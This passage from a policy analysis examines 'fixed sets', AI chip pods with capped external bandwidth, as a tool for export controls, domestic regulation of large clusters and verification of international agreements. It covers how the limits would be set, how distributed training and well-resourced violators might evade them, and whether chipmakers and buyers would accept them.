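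4. If no limit is low enough for training and high enough for inference, change the pod or the traffic. To slow the DeepSeek-sized run by a factor of 100, even with exchanges every 100 steps, the outgoing limit would have to be 0.6 MB/s, which is below Lucid's estimate for text. The text itself takes up only 0.4 MB/s, however, so stripping out the formatting at the edge of the pod might be enough. The regulator could also choose a pod too small to hold the model during training, which would force the owner to use a pipeline.

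5. Set a separate rule for loading models. It should speed up incoming traffic only, and either require a check of the file or allow it so rarely that the owner can't use it for regular training updates.

6. Put a hard limit on a real pod and pay an independent team to train through it. The team should try compressed exchanges, steady low traffic, pipelines and hidden connections, since the published prototype tested only the simplest form of DiLoCo.

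7. Review the limit when new chips, models or compression methods appear. INTELLECT-1 cut traffic about 200-fold in 2024, compared with sending 16-bit numbers at every step, and Covenant-72B cut it about 2,200-fold less than two years later. Another improvement of that size would cancel most of the slowdowns in the third step. An owner can refuse an update that lowers the limit on an existing pod, so the initial limit on a permanent fixed set needs enough margin for the years the pod will stay in use.

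## Deciding where to require fixed sets

A government might require fixed sets as a condition for exporting AI chips, as a rule for large clusters at home, or as a way to check that other countries are keeping an agreement to limit training. The hardware could be the same in all three cases, but the likely violator and the inspectors' access to the data center would differ.

| Use | Who has to trust whom | Likely violator | New chips or existing data centers |
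|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for easier export | The exporting government has to trust the chip, because it can't supervise the buyer. The buyer has to trust that the chip has no hidden controls. | A smuggler, a shell company or a foreign government | New chips |
| Domestic rule on large clusters | The regulator has to trust the operator's records or its own inspectors. | A company avoiding the rule | Existing data centers, rearranged under inspection |
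| Check on an international agreement | Each government has to trust equipment that a rival may have designed or handled. | A government | Existing data centers at first, new chips later |

Ansari divides violators into three levels by what they can do to a chip. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting mostly attack firmware or reorganize their workloads. Well-funded private groups can also attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage while a chip checks a license. Governments can cut chips open and rewire their circuits. Ansari thinks that even a government could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory. The cost of attacking chips individually protects fixed sets less than it protects most mechanisms, because an attacker may need to compromise only one chip per pod.

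### A condition for easier export

Export controls on AI chips treat every buyer in a country alike. CNAS (2024) explains that US officials cannot reliably find out who has a chip after it is exported. The controls also have to keep expanding, because better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed to train a dangerous model. A chip that limits its own use would give the government a reason to treat some sales more leniently.

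Tao Burga's 2025 proposal, published by rebuilding.tech, would have added this idea to an existing rule. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended some form of AI chip controls to all but 18 countries. An exception for small orders let each company in the partly restricted countries import up to the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The exception had no country-wide limit, so Burga expected smugglers to exploit it through shell companies, which cost as little as a few thousand dollars to set up.

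Burga would have cut the allowance to 200 chips in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, such as India, Malaysia and Singapore, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certification. Being sold in fixed sets was one of the features that could earn a chip that certification. A company that ran 1,700 H100s for a year at 40 percent utilization could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the number Rahman gives for GPT-4. In fixed sets of 72, the same chips would form about 24 pods, each able to perform 9 × 10²³ operations in that time.

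The draft rule gave manufacturers two ways to qualify. A chip could let officials verify regularly that it had not moved to a prohibited country, or it could be made much less useful for training, for example by a bottleneck on its links. Either way, the protection had to resist tampering or reveal it, and had to be costly to get around. Burga would have accepted limits on training after ten months, but location checks after only 60 days, because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. Most manufacturers would probably have chosen location checks, which cost less and don't reduce the chip's performance. A regulator who wants manufacturers to choose fixed sets would have to offer a larger allowance for them.

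Burga argues that because the proposal only added restrictions, the controls would be no weaker than before if certified chips proved easy to unlock. Burga would not use certification to permit sales to China or Russia, because a motivated government might defeat any such mechanism. The bureau's 2023 idea went further, since exempting fixed sets from the 3A090 classification could have opened the Chinese market to them.

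The government abandoned the underlying rule before anyone could amend it this way. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

### Clusters and chip links in current US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which now covers sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, sets no limit on cluster size or link speed. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

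Exporters must declare each chip's interconnect bandwidth, which the rule defines as the combined rate in both directions over all inputs and outputs. An independent American laboratory must confirm the figure for every shipment, and can test a sample to do so. But the rule sets no maximum bandwidth, so the test only shows that the exporter described the chip accurately. The rule also keeps the older restriction on supplying a "supercomputer" in China, which depends on the capacity of the whole machine.

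The bureau could add a fixed-set condition to this procedure and have the laboratory test complete pods. However, a product's exports to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in processing performance. A pod made only for export would have no American sales, so none could be exported to China unless the bureau counted it as the same product as the ordinary version. The H200 is also a poor basis for a fixed set because Hopper-generation chips don't encrypt NVLink traffic.

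The department has kept revising its controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to close a loophole.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require security mechanisms for exported chips in order to find smuggled ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits, certifications by American companies, location checks through signals to trusted servers, and other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce may choose, but it does not list a limit on cluster size or link speed. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can verify whether a chip has reached a prohibited destination.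 A fixed set would not meet that requirement by itself, because it works the same way in every country. The bill would also have the department study additional methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, and that study could include fixed sets.

The bill may soon become law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese buyers would be left with older Nvidia chips, which, like the H200, can't support a secure fixed set on their own.

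### A domestic rule on large clusters

A domestic regulator needs special chips less, because it can send inspectors, demand records and fine a company that lies. For domestic regulation, Ansari prefers tools such as cloud companies' records, identity checks on their customers, and licenses for large training runs, all of which governments can use now or soon.

A 2023 American executive order shows how a domestic rule can take link speed into account. As Ansari describes it, the order required cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking above 100 Gb/s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The computing threshold is equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on numerical precision. A data center divided into pods with an external limit of 1 GB/s, or 8 Gb/s, would have been well below the networking threshold. Exempting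 it would have been sensible if the company only served finished models, but would also have created a loophole, because low-communication training works at that speed.

Without a limit on links, regulators need other ways to detect split training runs. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe discussions at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Several participants thought that if a developer could split a run across about ten clusters, the reporting threshold might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would also have to compare activity across accounts to recognize a project spread over several of them, and this monitoring would mostly affect lawful users such as researchers and start-ups. A strict limit on traffic between pods would make splitting harder and reduce the need for such surveillance.

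A government that wanted its own companies to keep developing AI could not require fixed sets everywhere, because those companies need large clusters for training. It could instead require them only in data centers that owners register for inference. Existing network equipment can enforce the limit there, which is why Ansari rates limits enforced outside the chip as "near-term" but limits inside it as still "speculative".

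### A check on an international agreement

An international agreement would let inspectors enter data centers, but the owner might be a government with its own chip laboratories. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* argues that governments will find it hard to reach agreements on AI that they can't verify, and that chips are especially useful because they can enforce rules about their own use.

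Ansari is less confident about networking limits and rates them as applicable to a treaty only with caveats. Ansari centers a treaty on other mechanisms, which include counting each chip's operations, verifying training records, and physical inspection. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first.

The parties could start with the data centers they already have. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe two ways to limit communication between pods: slower cables and physical separation. Cameras, cable inspections and sealed enclosures would help stop the owner from reconnecting the pods after the inspectors leave. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take less than a year of research. Chips with built-in limits could follow as the parties replaced their hardware, but each government would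 worry that whoever designed the chips or signed their firmware had exempted their own side.

Fixed sets in declared data centers also do nothing about undeclared ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore combine fixed sets with a registry of chip production and a record of who holds each chip after manufacture.

### If distributed training keeps improving

Although Al Ramiah and colleagues want a way to pause large training runs worldwide, they call the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable". They cite Streaming DiLoCo's hundredfold saving in bandwidth. They also doubt that inspectors would notice a large run split into parts that each obeyed the cluster limit. They advise using fixed sets only alongside a mechanism that tracks or limits total computing.

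Supporters can reply that designers could set a lower external limit. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, a hundredfold reduction in communication would almost cancel the effect of the bureau's 1 GB/s limit. At 1 Mb/s, the same run would be about 480 times slower even with Covenant-72B's much larger reduction. However, a limit that low would leave little bandwidth for images or for loading a new model.

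Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could get around a cap on each chip's total operations by dividing a large run among many chips, and they mention limits on cluster size as a possible remedy. The cap and the cluster limit would each make the other harder to evade. However, a cap on operations is difficult to apply to chips used for inference, because a chip that serves customers all year performs as many operations as one that trains models. The hardware would have to distinguish inference from training or let the owner renew the allowance for approved work.

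Ansari also gives supporters a more modest standard, that a mechanism is useful against companies and private groups if cheating costs more than complying. A fixed set could meet that standard in a domestic system, where a company that wants to do a big training run can apply for a license instead of paying for the inefficiency of split training. It offers much less protection against a foreign government, or a company under an export ban, that has no legal alternative.

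### Lead time and the chips already in use

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, fixed sets would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari also estimates that the few companies and countries that make advanced chips will lose their ability to impose such a design between about 2032 and 2036. If they lose it near the start of that period, the new chips would arrive too late. Ansari recommends that governments fund the research now but avoid passing laws that assume it has already succeeded.

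Buyers are accumulating unrestricted chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that researchers expected Chinese factories to make that year. In about 15 days, a million H200s joined in one cluster at 40 percent utilization could perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. Selling fixed sets to the same companies could help them train models, because they could move their inference to the fixed sets and free the H200s for training.

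Chip makers may also resist. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could meet such requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Location checks are much simpler than fixed sets, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Nvidia could build a restricted pod, but it suggests that a regulator should get its own technical advice. Burga's approach would reduce this problem by making the manufacturer prove that its mechanism works before it can sell more chips.

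### Whether buyers would accept them

Fixed sets limit what a buyer can do with its chips. A cloud company can normally rent 10,000 accelerators to one customer for training and later divide them among many customers for inference. With fixed sets it could offer only inference and smaller training jobs, so it would probably want a lower price or access to chips it could not otherwise buy. Access is a strong incentive in Burga's example, where a company would choose between 200 unrestricted chips and 1,700 certified ones.

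The incentive is weaker for buyers who have another supplier. Tang and Tran write that the H200 keeps an advantage over Huawei's Ascend accelerators in software, energy efficiency and cluster-scale networking. A fixed set would remove the networking advantage, making Huawei's chips look better by comparison. They also cite reports that the Chinese government makes some imports conditional on purchases of domestic chips, and they warn that each new condition on American chips gives a country another reason to rely on its own chips.

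Buyers may also suspect that a chip with one built-in restriction contains others. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, a weaker accelerator made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Tang and Tran note that Nvidia has since developed software that can show which country a chip is in, and that the company stresses it can't use this software to disable chips.

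RAND held a workshop with 13 experts in April 2024, and its June 2025 account of the discussion favors narrow mechanisms. A permanent fixed set fits that preference better than an adjustable cap because it restricts only communication outside the pod and accepts no commands after the sale.

Even with a permanent set, the buyer has to trust that the security circuits do nothing else. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for these circuits, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so anyone can examine them. A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so a cautious buyer would also want to take apart a few chips from each delivery.
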